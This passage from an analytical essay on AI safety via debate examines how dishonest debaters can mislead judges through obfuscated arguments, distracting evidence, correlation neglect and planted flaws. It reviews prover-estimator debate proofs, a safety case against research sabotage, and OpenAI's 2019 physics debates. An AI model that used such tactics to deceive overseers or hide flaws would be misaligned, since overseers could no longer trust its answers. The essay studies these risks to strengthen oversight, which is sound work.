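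Kovařík and Carey's last kind of hard question involves distracting evidence, which is a fact that seems to rule out the true answer until somebody reveals a second fact that explains it away. For example, a judge might begin a debate believing that a bridge is 80% likely to be safe. The dishonest debater points out that an inspector once found a serious crack, and the judge's belief drops almost to zero. The honest debater replies that engineers have since replaced that section, and the belief returns to 80%. The crack and the repair were both so unlikely beforehand that neither had affected the judge's prior.

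Five such problems would fill a five-round debate. If the honest debater speaks last, it explains the fifth problem and the judge ends at 80%, having learned nothing else about the bridge, so the result is erasure. If the dishonest debater speaks last, the fifth problem goes unanswered and the judge ends near zero, which is steering. If each explanation takes two turns, the honest debater can explain only two of the five problems and loses whoever speaks last. Distraction and obfuscation are both dangerous because raising a doubt takes less work than settling it.

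### Swapping the order as a test

In both the bridge example and the example of the lamp with rarely raised switches, the verdict depends on who speaks last, which an experimenter could detect. Kovařík and Carey use this as a diagnostic. Let δ be the difference between the judge's final belief when the debater arguing for "yes" speaks second and when that debater speaks first. They show that the worst-case error of the debate is at least δ/2, because the truth cannot be within less than δ/2 of both beliefs. For the bridge, δ is about 0.8, so the error is at least about 0.4. They advise suspecting any debate whose outcome changes substantially with the speaking order.

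A debate can pass this test and still produce a large error. The ten-switch lamp gives 50% in either order and the ten-fact conjunction gives 3% in either order, so δ is zero in both cases, although the errors are 0.5 and 0.97. Order effects may also have psychological causes, and Kovařík and Carey mention that anchoring could benefit the first speaker. Among language models, the order effect seems to favour the first speaker in some studies and the second in others. In the simulated debates of *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the first speaker won between 58% and 69% of the time, depending on the model and the side, whereas *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a bias towards the second debater.

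### Independent evidence and unequal persuasiveness

When someone decides which car to buy, each consideration adds something for or against, and none changes what the others mean. Kovařík and Carey model such questions by assuming the features are independent evidence. The calculation is simplest in log-odds. An answer to which the judge gives probability p has log-odds of log(p/(1 − p)), using natural logarithms, so 50% becomes 0, 90% about 2.2 and 10% about −2.2. The strength of an argument is the logarithm of how many times more likely the revealed fact would be if the answer were right than if it were wrong. An argument of strength 1.0 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and an argument of strength 1.5 by about 4.5.

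Strengths add up, so each debater does best to use its N strongest arguments, and the judge ends at

final log-odds = prior log-odds + the N strongest arguments for the answer − the N strongest against it.

The order of speaking makes no difference. Suppose the honest debater has three arguments of strength 1.0 and the dishonest debater three of strength 1.5. The total is 3.0 − 4.5 = −1.5. A judge who began at 50% ends at 18% and accepts the false answer. A judge who began at 90% has log-odds of 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7, ends at 67%, and still accepts the true one. If both sides can keep producing arguments of these strengths, the judge's belief in the true answer develops like this:

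| Prior belief in the true answer | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 8% | 1% |
| 75% | 40% | 20% | 2% |
| 90% | 67% | 42% | 6% |

Kovařík and Carey's judge assesses every argument's strength correctly, but the strengths add up in the same way when a judge gets them wrong, which gives a simple theory of unequal persuasiveness. If the judge finds the honest and dishonest arguments equally strong, they cancel and the judge returns to its prior, so erasure is the special case of equal persuasiveness. If the dishonest side seems stronger, every round pushes the judge towards the false answer, and steering succeeds once the total push exceeds the prior log-odds of the true answer. With a push of 0.5 log-odds per round, the judge still favours the true answer after three rounds only if it initially gave that answer a probability above 82%.

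Longer debates help if the dishonest debater runs out of arguments. Suppose the honest side has ten arguments of strength 1.0 and the dishonest side has only three of strength 1.5. A judge who began at 50% and heard all of them would end up 99.6% confident in the honest side. After three rounds the judge is only 18% confident, but after five this rises to 62%, because the dishonest debater has nothing to say in the last two. A debater who obfuscates by following Barnes and Christiano's recipe, however, can produce new claims for as long as the debate lasts, so extra rounds may only mislead the judge further.

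A judge who only counts arguments may learn nothing. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have tended to help or harm productivity. Of 40 historical increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other. The politician has time to check four examples from each of two partisan economists, and both can supply four, so the count is tied.

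Heckett and Conitzer solve this by rewarding the side with more examples to choose from. The politician could announce beforehand that examples from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages, but an economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that qualify than one with 8. More generally, the politician could publish a random ranking and let the higher-ranked submission win. If each economist submitted one example, the right side would win 80% of the time. If each submitted four and the politician ranked every possible set of four, the right side would win 99.8% of the time, because there are 35,960 ways to choose four examples from 32 and only 70 ways to choose four from 8. The method requires that the judge can verify each submission and that the wrong side has fewer to choose from. Obfuscated arguments probably violate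 both conditions.

### Arguments that are not independent

Adding up the strengths of arguments also fails when the arguments depend on one another and the judge does not notice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. A person makes it when they read the same rumour in five newspapers and count it as five independent reports. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, find no limit to how far a sender can exploit such a person.

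The receiver in Levy and colleagues' model has a correct prior and knows exactly how reliable each signal is on its own. Its only mistake is to assume that the signals are independent. The sender designs all the signals together, committing in advance to how they will depend on the truth. They prove that as the number of signals grows, the sender can, with probability approaching 1, make the receiver hold almost any belief the sender chooses, including a different one for each state of the world.

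Their main example has an "evil" sender who wants the receiver to be at least two-thirds confident of whichever of two equally likely answers is false. The sender can succeed a third of the time with one signal, half the time with three, and two-thirds of the time with ten. With ten signals, the sender makes all ten point to the truth a third of the time and only four the rest of the time, so each signal taken alone is right with probability 60%. When only four point to the truth, the other six point to the false answer, and the receiver's belief in the truth falls to about 31%. A receiver who knew the arrangement could work out the truth with certainty from the same signals.

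A sender who always wants the same answer can mislead a judge who takes arguments at face value just by repeating itself. The prosecutor in the last section could get at most 60% of defendants convicted by a judge who understood the investigation. If the judge mistook one result for ten independent findings, then by Levy and colleagues' formula the prosecutor could get about 94% convicted, including 64 of every 70 innocent people. The equivalent in a debate would be making one argument in ten different wordings. Kovařík and Carey note that a designer can automatically forbid repeated phrases but has to rely on the judge to recognise paraphrases.

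The steps of an obfuscated argument depend on each other in a way that misleads such a judge. In Barnes and Christiano's argument with one false step among 1,024, a judge might correctly believe that any given step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. If it treats the steps as independent, it will put the chance that they are all true at (1,023/1,024)¹⁰²⁴, or about 37%, when the real chance is zero because one step is false. An error this large could greatly distort the judge's estimate of a claim it had thought 5% likely.

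Levy and colleagues call their result a worst case, in which the sender has no opponent, can use as many signals as it likes, and faces a receiver who does not suspect any dependence between them. In a debate, the honest side could tell the judge that ten arguments rest on one premise. But competition does not automatically protect people. *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, by the same economists, studies rival political campaigns aimed at voters who neglect correlation, and finds that competition moves the opinions of different groups in different ways and increases polarisation at the extremes. Swapping the order of the speakers would not expose the problem either, because, as *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out, the order of the signals is irrelevant under correlation neglect, although it matters under other biases.

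### Supplying the interpretation

Debaters often agree on the facts and argue over what those facts mean. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a persuader who cannot add or hide data and can only propose an interpretation of data that everyone has seen. The receiver cannot come up with interpretations on its own. It adopts whichever interpretation it has heard makes the data most probable given its prior. It also ignores the persuader's motives and the fact that the persuader chose the interpretation after seeing the data.

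Suppose an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. In truth, every company had the same chance of success. If the investor knew nothing about this chance beforehand, he would estimate a 57% chance that the next company succeeds. The entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, and the estimate rises to 80%. The investor finds this story more convincing than the truth because the record had a probability of 8.3% under the story and 1.7% under the true account.

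Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that such persuasion has a limit. An interpretation that fits the data very well cannot change beliefs much, because it implies that the data were to be expected. If the data had probability d under the judge's own account, a persuader can raise the probability of any possibility by a factor of at most 1/d. For the entrepreneur's record, that factor is 60, so a possibility with a prior of 1% could rise to 60%. If the judge had thought the data 50% likely, the factor would be only 2. Long and irregular records therefore give a persuader the most freedom. Adding more data of the same kind can increase that freedom, unless the new data are open to only one interpretation.

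The effect of an opponent depends on what the opponent is willing to say. An entrepreneur who may propose any interpretation can raise the investor's estimate to 99% against an opponent who only gives the true account. The entrepreneur can reach only 76% against an opponent who wants the estimate to be correct but will use a false story to get there. If the opponent wants the estimate to be as low as possible, the investor ends at the prior of 50%. Each side can defeat a story that fits imperfectly by offering one that fits better, until the winning story is that this record was bound to happen whatever the entrepreneur's chances. The investor learns nothing from that story, even though it fits perfectly, because it makes the record equally likely whatever those chances are.

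On this theory, a debater who sticks to the accurate account risks having the opponent steer the judge away from it, while two debaters who will say whatever wins return the judge to the prior. Because debate training rewards both sides for winning, it may push even the debater with the correct answer towards stories that fit the evidence too well. These results assume that the receiver, here the judge, is open to every conceivable interpretation, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider unrealistic. When they restrict the interpretations in an example, competition moves the receiver only part of the way back to the prior.

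### Replies that only seem to defeat an argument

A persuader can also win by attacking a part of the judge's current view that has little to do with the question. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) considers a sender who wants to convince someone that one thing does not affect another, when it does. Someone who reasons carefully cannot be persuaded of this, but a naive person can be if they hold some other mistaken belief about the causes involved. The sender exposes that mistake and offers a replacement causal account that also leaves out the true link, which the paper calls "persuasion by nitpicking".

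In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski calls an explanation of what is wrong with an argument a defeater, and assumes that every bad argument has one. Debate might still fail, because good arguments may have pseudo-defeaters, which are wrong replies that convince the judge at first. If a debater can always find one, each statement overturns the one before and the last speaker wins. For this to happen, the judge only has to find the latest reply convincing, whereas in the lamp example it needed a skewed prior.

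Demski proposed to discourage false replies by scoring each turn separately. Suppose a debater earns one point for a convincing reply and loses one point if the opponent refutes it, and the debate has a 10% chance of ending after any turn. A false reply then earns one point and loses 0.9 points on average, a net gain of 0.1. Demski therefore set the penalty at two points, which raises the average loss to 1.8 points.

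Rohin Shah replied in the comments on the essay that this creates a different problem, because the first debater can open with a falsehood and the second may concede rather than risk two points on a true rebuttal that the first could falsely rebut. Demski acknowledged that he had no strong case for his scoring rule. Shah also argued that if every argument has a convincing reply, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy, because nothing in the game would distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. Honesty wins if true arguments eventually reach a point that has no convincing reply and the debate is long enough to get there. Demski still hoped that false replies, even if they always exist, are harder to find than true ones.

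### Sorting the questions

Two further types of question matter for debate, and both follow from the cases above. One is whether something exists, such as a security flaw in a program. A single example proves that it does, but proving that it doesn't requires checking everywhere, which is a conjunction. Suppose a program has ten modules, each with a 10% chance of containing a flaw, and the judge starts with a 35% belief that the program has none. If the honest debater can point to a flaw, the debate is over. But the honest debater may know that there is a flaw, perhaps because the program crashes, without being able to find it. The dishonest debater then shows the judge five clean modules, using only true facts to raise the judge's belief that the program has no flaws to 59%. The judge would be right to update this way if the modules had been picked at random, but a debater who knows which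 modules are clean will choose those.

The other type of question has many possible answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) observes that a debater who is free to choose a position will defend the one most likely to win, and that some positions may be easier to defend than others for reasons unrelated to their truth. More wrong answers give a dishonest debater more to choose from. If each wrong answer has an independent 20% chance of being easier to defend than the truth, a debater with one wrong answer can win 20% of the time, and a debater with nine can win 87% of the time. This is a weaker power than full steering, because the debater cannot necessarily win with whichever answer it likes.

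The table assumes a judge who takes arguments at face value. Distracting evidence can make any of these types worse.

| Type of question | Example | How the judge's belief moves | Failure it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, even prior | Are an odd number of switches up? | Stays at 50% until the last fact | Erasure |
| Parity, skewed prior | The same, when switches are rarely up | Swings with each new fact | Steering by whoever speaks last |
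| Conjunction | Do all ten safety conditions hold? | Rises slowly if they do, and falls to zero once a debater shows one that fails | A true claim loses if the prior was against it, as under erasure |
| Independent evidence | Which of two cars is the better buy? | Prior plus the difference in strength between the two sides | Erasure if the sides seem equally strong; steering if the dishonest side's advantage exceeds the prior |
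| Existence against absence | Does this program contain a security flaw? | One example settles it; each clean module favours "no" | The prior decides if there is no flaw; steering towards "no" if there is one that the honest debater cannot find |
| Many wrong answers | Which of ten designs is best? | Depends on which wrong answer the debater picks | Steering towards the wrong answer that is easiest to defend |

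## What the proofs about debate protocols guarantee

Computer scientists have mostly varied the rules of debate rather than the judge. They assume a judge who assesses small steps correctly and look for rules under which the truthful debater wins. Here too, the default rule largely determines whether an obfuscated argument leads to a false win, a draw or the loss of a true answer.

### Unlimited debaters and limited ones

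The judge in Irving and colleagues' 2018 theorem is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. It can settle the problems in the class P on its own, and those in NP if a debater may give it a solution to check. Each further reply lets it settle a higher class of problems, and it can settle everything in PSPACE if the number of replies can grow with the length of the question.

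A debater wins in this model if the opponent has no reply that changes the judge's mind. This rule is safe when the debaters have unlimited computing power, because the opponent would find any flaw, so obfuscated arguments can't exist. When the debaters' computing power is limited, a dishonest debater wins if the flaw in their argument is too hard for the opponent to find. Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE.

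Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is probably much smaller. MA is named for Merlin, who writes a complete proof of reasonable length, and Arthur, who checks it in polynomial time. Arthur may toss coins, for instance to choose which steps to read. A problem is in MA if every true claim has a proof that Arthur accepts with probability above two thirds, and he accepts any supposed proof of a false claim with probability below one third.

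If the debaters don't know where a flaw is, they can only pick a step at random, which Arthur could do without them. He can then trust an argument only if it is short enough to check in full or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. Twenty random checks almost always miss the single false step in Barnes and Christiano's 1,024-step argument. But if a false conclusion required a quarter of the steps to be false, twenty checks would miss all the false steps only about 0.3% of the time.

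A judge who keeps to this limit avoids false wins but has to reject true conclusions whose arguments are long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions rest on such arguments. An expert can often be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check.

### Writing everything out, and planting questions

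The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* works within this limit. Debater A writes out all of its reasoning in steps that a person could judge. Debater B picks one step, and the judge checks only that step. If it is correct, A wins. Letting A win by default is safe here because both debaters can predict how a person would judge each step, so B can find a false one by reading through them all. An honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and it needs only a little more computation than it took to solve the problem. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the reasoning is.

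Obfuscation therefore produces no false wins, but the protocol does not work for true answers whose full justification is too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a model that learned an efficient shortcut during training, where the same reasoning in human terms might take as many steps as there are items in the training data.

Recursion could shorten the explanation A has to write. Suppose A's reasoning takes 1,000 steps that only an AI can follow, and each step takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. A full explanation would take a million steps. If B picks one of the original steps and A explains only that one, A writes 2,000 steps in total. But B has to know which step to pick. When the argument is obfuscated, B can't find the flawed step, and if it picks a sound one instead, A again wins with a false conclusion.

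*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes letting B test whether A can answer the kind of question its argument depends on. Suppose A claims, for each of many ranges, that a large number has no prime factor in that range. B multiplies two secret primes and asks a fresh copy of A, which has not seen the debate, the same kind of question about the product. If the copy says that a range contains no prime factor when B knows it contains one of the secret primes, B can prove the copy wrong.

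The copy can answer that it doesn't know, and B must then go back to picking a step from the original argument. This answer would count against A only if the two questions were equally hard. The proposers acknowledged that they could not formalise this assumption in a useful way. B also cannot always plant an answer. For proof-of-work puzzles, the kind Bitcoin miners solve, inventing a puzzle with a known solution can be as hard as solving one.

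### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, a prover defends an answer, and an estimator only has to say how likely each part of the defence is to be true. It never has to name the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which presents a newer protocol, describes this one as handling a broader class of problems than doubly-efficient debate. A debate proceeds as follows:

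1. The prover answers a question "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether the estimator's figure is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together decide it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These probabilities imply a new figure for the claim itself. If the new figure differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses the difference.
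5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for d rounds in all.
6. The human judge decides whether the last chosen subclaim is true. The prover again says which way the estimator is wrong, and gains or loses the difference between the estimator's figure and the verdict.

At step 4, the protocol draws random outcomes from the estimator's probabilities, which gives the same result on average. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small opening reward, proportional to the probability the estimator assigned to the prover's answer.

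Later rounds of the debate count for more. The judge's check has weight 1, the round before it has weight r, the round before that r², and so on back to the opening reward, which has weight rᵈ⁺¹. The ratio r depends on how stable the designer requires an argument to be. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set r = 1/ρ. The main theorem in their original preprint had an error, which they fixed by correcting the definition of stability.

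They illustrate stability with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 8 of 12 studies do, an estimator has to doubt two of the eight to overturn the majority. If it is certain that two are flawed but doesn't identify them, it gives each of the eight a 25% chance of being flawed. Its doubt about the conclusion can therefore be at most four times its doubt about each study, so ρ is 4 and r is ¼.

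Now suppose the debate has one round and a dishonest estimator gives this true claim a probability of only 20%. It can stay consistent by giving each of the eight studies a 20% chance of being flawed. The prover then picks one, the judge finds it sound, and the prover gains 0.2. Alternatively, the estimator can admit that all eight studies are sound. Its implied probability for the claim then jumps from 20% to 100%, and the prover gains a quarter of the difference, which is also 0.2. The opening reward of about 0.01 brings the prover's total to 0.21 either way. An honest estimator would have lost only the opening reward of (¼)², or about 0.06, so the estimator does worse by lying.

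### Why a lie earns nothing, and a fragile truth almost nothing

A lying prover could use Barnes and Christiano's argument with one false step among 1,024, which takes ten rounds of splitting a claim into two. The estimator knows that the conclusion is false, so it gives the conclusion a probability of zero and the prover gets no opening reward. It doesn't know which of the two premises is false, so it gives each a 50% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. Whichever premise the prover chooses, the estimator gives each of the next two subclaims 75%. This rises to 87.5% after the third split and 1,023/1,024 after the tenth. These probabilities are consistent with one another, so the prover gains nothing on average from the comparisons between rounds.

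That leaves the judge's check, where the prover's average gain is exactly zero whether it says the estimator's figure is too low or too high. If it says "too low", it is right in 1,023 debates out of 1,024 and gains 1/1,024 each time, but it loses 1,023/1,024 in the other debate. Saying "too high" swaps the gains and losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove something similar for lies in general. An estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can find probabilities that the prover cannot tell apart from the truth, on average over the questions. The prover's expected reward is then at most the share of questions it answers correctly, divided by ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error term, so a prover that always lies can expect almost no reward.

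The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The procedure in the proof requires the true answers, so it cannot be run in practice. The bound on the estimator's size also grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, so the prover can use only a few at a time. Researchers have since tried training models with the protocol.

The next difficulty concerns true claims. Suppose that all 1,024 steps are true, and that a dishonest estimator denies the conclusion using exactly the same probabilities as before. The following table compares this with the case above, and with a case in which the prover knows where its own flaw is:

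| The argument | Estimator's figure for the last step | What the prover does | Prover's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True conclusion, every step true | 1,023/1,024 | Says "too low" and is always right | About 0.001 |
| False conclusion, nobody knows which step is false | 1,023/1,024 | Guesses | 0 |
| False conclusion, the prover knows which step is false | 1,023/1,024 | Leads the debate to that step and says "too high" | About 0.999 |

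A prover scores only a thousandth of a point more for telling the truth than for the obfuscated lie. An argument whose steps must all be true is as unstable as an argument can be, and its ρ equals the number of subclaims in each round, here 2. The protocol then guarantees a truthful prover a score of at least 1/2¹¹, or about 0.0005. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' estimate, developers would need on the order of 2¹⁰ debates to get a useful training signal, which is about the number of steps to check.

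A developer who wants a stronger signal can set ρ lower. With ρ at 1.2, a truthful prover with a sufficiently stable argument earns at least 0.13. But the estimator would now lose only 0.001 by denying the true answer in the 1,024-step case, compared with 0.13 by admitting it. The prover therefore earns almost nothing for an answer that both sides know is true. Obfuscation no longer produces false wins, but the rule that prevents them also penalises honest arguments with the same structure.

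### What the protocol produces

The protocol produces the prover's answer and a payoff, but it doesn't give the judge a verdict on the original question. The payoff from one debate can be misleading, since the prover with the obfuscated argument comes out slightly ahead in 1,023 debates out of 1,024 if it always says "too low". Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proved that the payoffs reward a prover for learning to answer correctly. They write that they have not proved that the judge can tell who is right on every question.

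Their guarantee about answers applies once training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. It also requires that, on nearly all questions, the prover has a stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim in it. To guarantee that more than 95% of answers are correct in debates like the one about the drug, the theorem requires stable arguments for at least 99.94% of the questions.

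If too few questions have such arguments, the prover's average payoff will fall below a known threshold, and the developer can tell that training has failed. But the developer can't tell from an average which questions lack such arguments. Buhl and colleagues write that unstable questions "return no answer", but in the published protocol the prover always has to say "yes" or "no". A developer would therefore need a further rule for deciding which answers to withhold.

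On a question where the prover can only obfuscate, it can still earn reward only in the opening, by giving an answer to which the estimator already assigns a high probability. This resembles erasure, with the estimator's initial estimate in place of the judge's prior. If the estimator can identify the correct answer on its own, as in the factoring example, this gives the prover an incentive to answer truthfully. Otherwise, the debate adds nothing to the estimator's guess.

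### Barnes's objection

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced the protocol to readers of the AI Alignment Forum. In a comment, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment and added that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. He hoped to see more human debates and more datasets designed to look for it.

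Jacob Pfau, one of Buhl's co-authors, asked Barnes why she was unmoved. He wrote that even if she already knew that obfuscation need only threaten completeness, the result should still be news to most people who had heard of the problem. Barnes replied that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem. The problem in the 2020 essay was how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she did not think the new protocol could do that for the essay's examples.

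The mathematics seems to support her. She pointed out that the stability condition rules out arguments in which every step has to hold, and the honest proof that a primality test works is one of these. The later correction to the theorem doesn't change this, as the 1,024-step example shows.

Barnes would prefer a protocol that detects whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. They could probably find one in the proof of a primality test, but not in the claim that RSA-2048 has no factors. Prover-estimator debate makes little use of this difference, because an estimator can assign a little doubt to each step in both cases.

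Her other hope is that obfuscated arguments will be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because most things a debater knows have a compact and stable argument. She thought counterexamples to the second reason were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. The model may translate a sentence correctly but have no argument for its translation that a person could follow.

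Brown-Cohen and Irving can use voting to make arguments stable where there is enough independent evidence. If nine independent sources are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, and one bad source rarely changes the result. But if all nine copied the same original, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that when a developer uses voting this way, both soundness and completeness depend on the sources being independent. The protocol doesn't check that they are, and a judge prone to correlation neglect, which means treating correlated sources as independent, would be badly placed to check.

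Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't, but he was unsure what would count as independent evidence there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean to verify the mathematical subclaims, and debate for the ones that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

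### A biased judge and a better-informed prover

In the same discussion, Charlie Steiner raised the separate problem that people might always rate claims with a positive tone as probable. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so it could then lead the debate to a false step that the judge will accept. Steiner thought the estimator had no defence. If it gives this step a low probability, it loses when the judge checks the step. If it gives a high probability, it has to raise its probabilities for the claims above to match, until it has endorsed the false conclusion.

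The theorems do not exclude this, because they treat the judge's answers to the smallest questions as the truth. Irving replied by separating whether a full debate, in which judges examined every branch of the argument, would reach the right answer from whether a short debate reaches the same answer as the full one. The proofs address only the second question, and a systematic bias can lead even the full debate to the wrong answer. Irving called this a big issue, particularly because developers hope to use such methods to oversee automated safety research, and because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

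This is steering without obfuscation, since both debaters may know which step is false. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by judges to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. They suggest comparing people's judgments with known answers in fields such as mathematics, though the results may not carry over to other fields. They also suggest letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased.

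Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. In the last row of the table, the estimator spreads its doubt evenly, and this prover gains almost a full point by leading the debate to its own false step. The estimator could learn to expect this and rate every step as false, but the prover could then choose true steps and say the estimates are too low.

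Irving answered that the protocol assumes both sides have the same heuristics, for instance because they are copies of one model. He thinks the prover should be unable to hide a flaw if the estimator can also see its reasoning or context. He accepted that this fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model, and said that any such protocol needs the estimator to know what the prover knows. The guarantee against false wins therefore covers flaws that neither side can find, but not flaws that the prover planted and can conceal.

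### What the safety case takes from the proofs

Buhl and colleagues' safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. They want to show that debate training has made the agent honest enough that its remaining errors cannot add up to serious harm. This requires a debate game in which no dishonest answer earns more than an honest one.

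They reject older protocols on the grounds that obfuscation forces a draw. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A liar who would otherwise lose can obfuscate and get 0. If the honest debater's argument is also too long to verify, the honest debater gets 0 too, so training does not favour honesty. Under some protocols the liar wins outright, but a draw is enough to remove the penalty for lying. They chose prover-estimator debate because its designers intended it to make obfuscation a losing strategy.

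The safety case then needs evidence for the stability condition, that small errors in the debate won't change its conclusions. Buhl and colleagues did not yet know how to support this and left the space for evidence blank. They argue that instability would make the system less useful but not less safe, because it would not lead to false answers. Their argument holds only if the developer can recognise when the protocol has failed on a question and withhold the agent's answer.

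They also describe a way for a false claim to win without any hidden step. A prover might use a word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim is true by itself but the argument is invalid. A judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss the change. Barnes and Christiano's earlier rules included cross-examination, which lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent about what a statement meant. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, but Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine them.

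## What debates between people show

The first evidence about how people handle obfuscated arguments came from debates about physics that a team at OpenAI staged in the second half of 2019. As Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup*, the team wanted rules under which an expert does best by giving the right answer, even when the judge is a layperson.

### The physics debates

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little calculation but a good understanding of the concepts. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two people who understood the puzzle debated it, one defending the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, and the team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

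The team originally planned to compare the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. Those comparisons would have helped to distinguish misleading the judges from leaving them uninformed. But even very capable and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably pick the right answer. The team replaced the baselines with the 90% target, which was quicker to check, and concentrated on repairing the rules.

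In the early debates, people exchanged free text, and the dishonest debater could dodge questions. When an opponent asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, one debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. The team responded by making debaters list short claims and objections. Each round then took up one disputed claim from the round before, so the judge had to settle only a narrow point at the end.

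This made ambiguity a bigger problem. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more, but the water would spill only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. The debater switched between these two meanings of "the iceberg" depending on which step was under attack. The remedy was to cross-examine a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. People can't be copied, so the researchers proposed that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate should answer instead.

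Barnes and Christiano describe further repairs. Debaters had to give up a little of their score to choose the next claim, which stopped them from returning endlessly to the same question. A new scoring rule rewarded accurate probabilities. If the judge just picks a winner, a debater who says 99.99% beats one who correctly says 98% in 98 debates out of 100. The judges hired online were often inattentive, so the team accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. After all these repairs, the team still had no answer to obfuscated arguments.

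### A dishonest tree and an honest one

Barnes and Christiano drew the arguments as trees, with the conclusion at the top and the supporting claims below. One tree lays out a dishonest argument for the answer "It speeds up". The argument rests on two subquestions, and the conclusion should follow if the answer to both is "yes". Each subquestion rests on further subquestions, and at every early fork it is unclear which half contains the mistake. A commenter noticed that in another tree, about a ball on a string, the honest debater had doubted each part equally, which is what someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have done.

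The honest argument trees were just as unwieldy, with about 30 nodes each when less than half written out. An argument about three icebergs had more than 20 nodes and had reached a final step on only one branch. The debater who wrote it expected to lose if the judge examined the ninth node, because they had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages they could quote.

At the final steps of the honest trees, the debaters' largest disagreement was about 100% versus 96%. That gap matters because a conclusion that depends on 30 independent steps, each with a 96% chance of being true, has only a 29% chance of being true. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. The threshold is this high because of the scoring rule. If one debater says 99.9% and the other 96%, a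 logarithmic rule favours the first only when the judge's own probability is above about 98.9%.

The judge's usual level of confidence therefore acts as a default rule. In an honest tree, the honest debater vouches for each step and the dishonest one doubts it slightly. In a dishonest tree, the roles are reversed. A judge who is 97% sure of every plausible step sides with the doubter in both cases, rejecting the true conclusion along with the false one, while a judge who is 99.5% sure accepts both conclusions.

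As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could take any physics question they had been studying and build an obfuscated argument that was indistinguishable from an honest one. But they had not systematically shown the transcripts to other experts. They also did not publish a count of the judges' verdicts, so we can't tell from their debates whether judges fell back on their first guess or followed the dishonest debater.

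The rules would have made such a tally hard to interpret anyway. In the 2019 version, Barnes and colleagues assumed that an argument was correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. To be cautious, they also let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. The dishonest debater could therefore win without the judge believing the false answer.

The same tactic appeared in some free-text debates, but Barnes and Christiano were less sure how much it helped there. A dishonest debater who can write anything can already be vague, draw attention away from a weak point or deliberately misread the opponent.

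### Debates about stories

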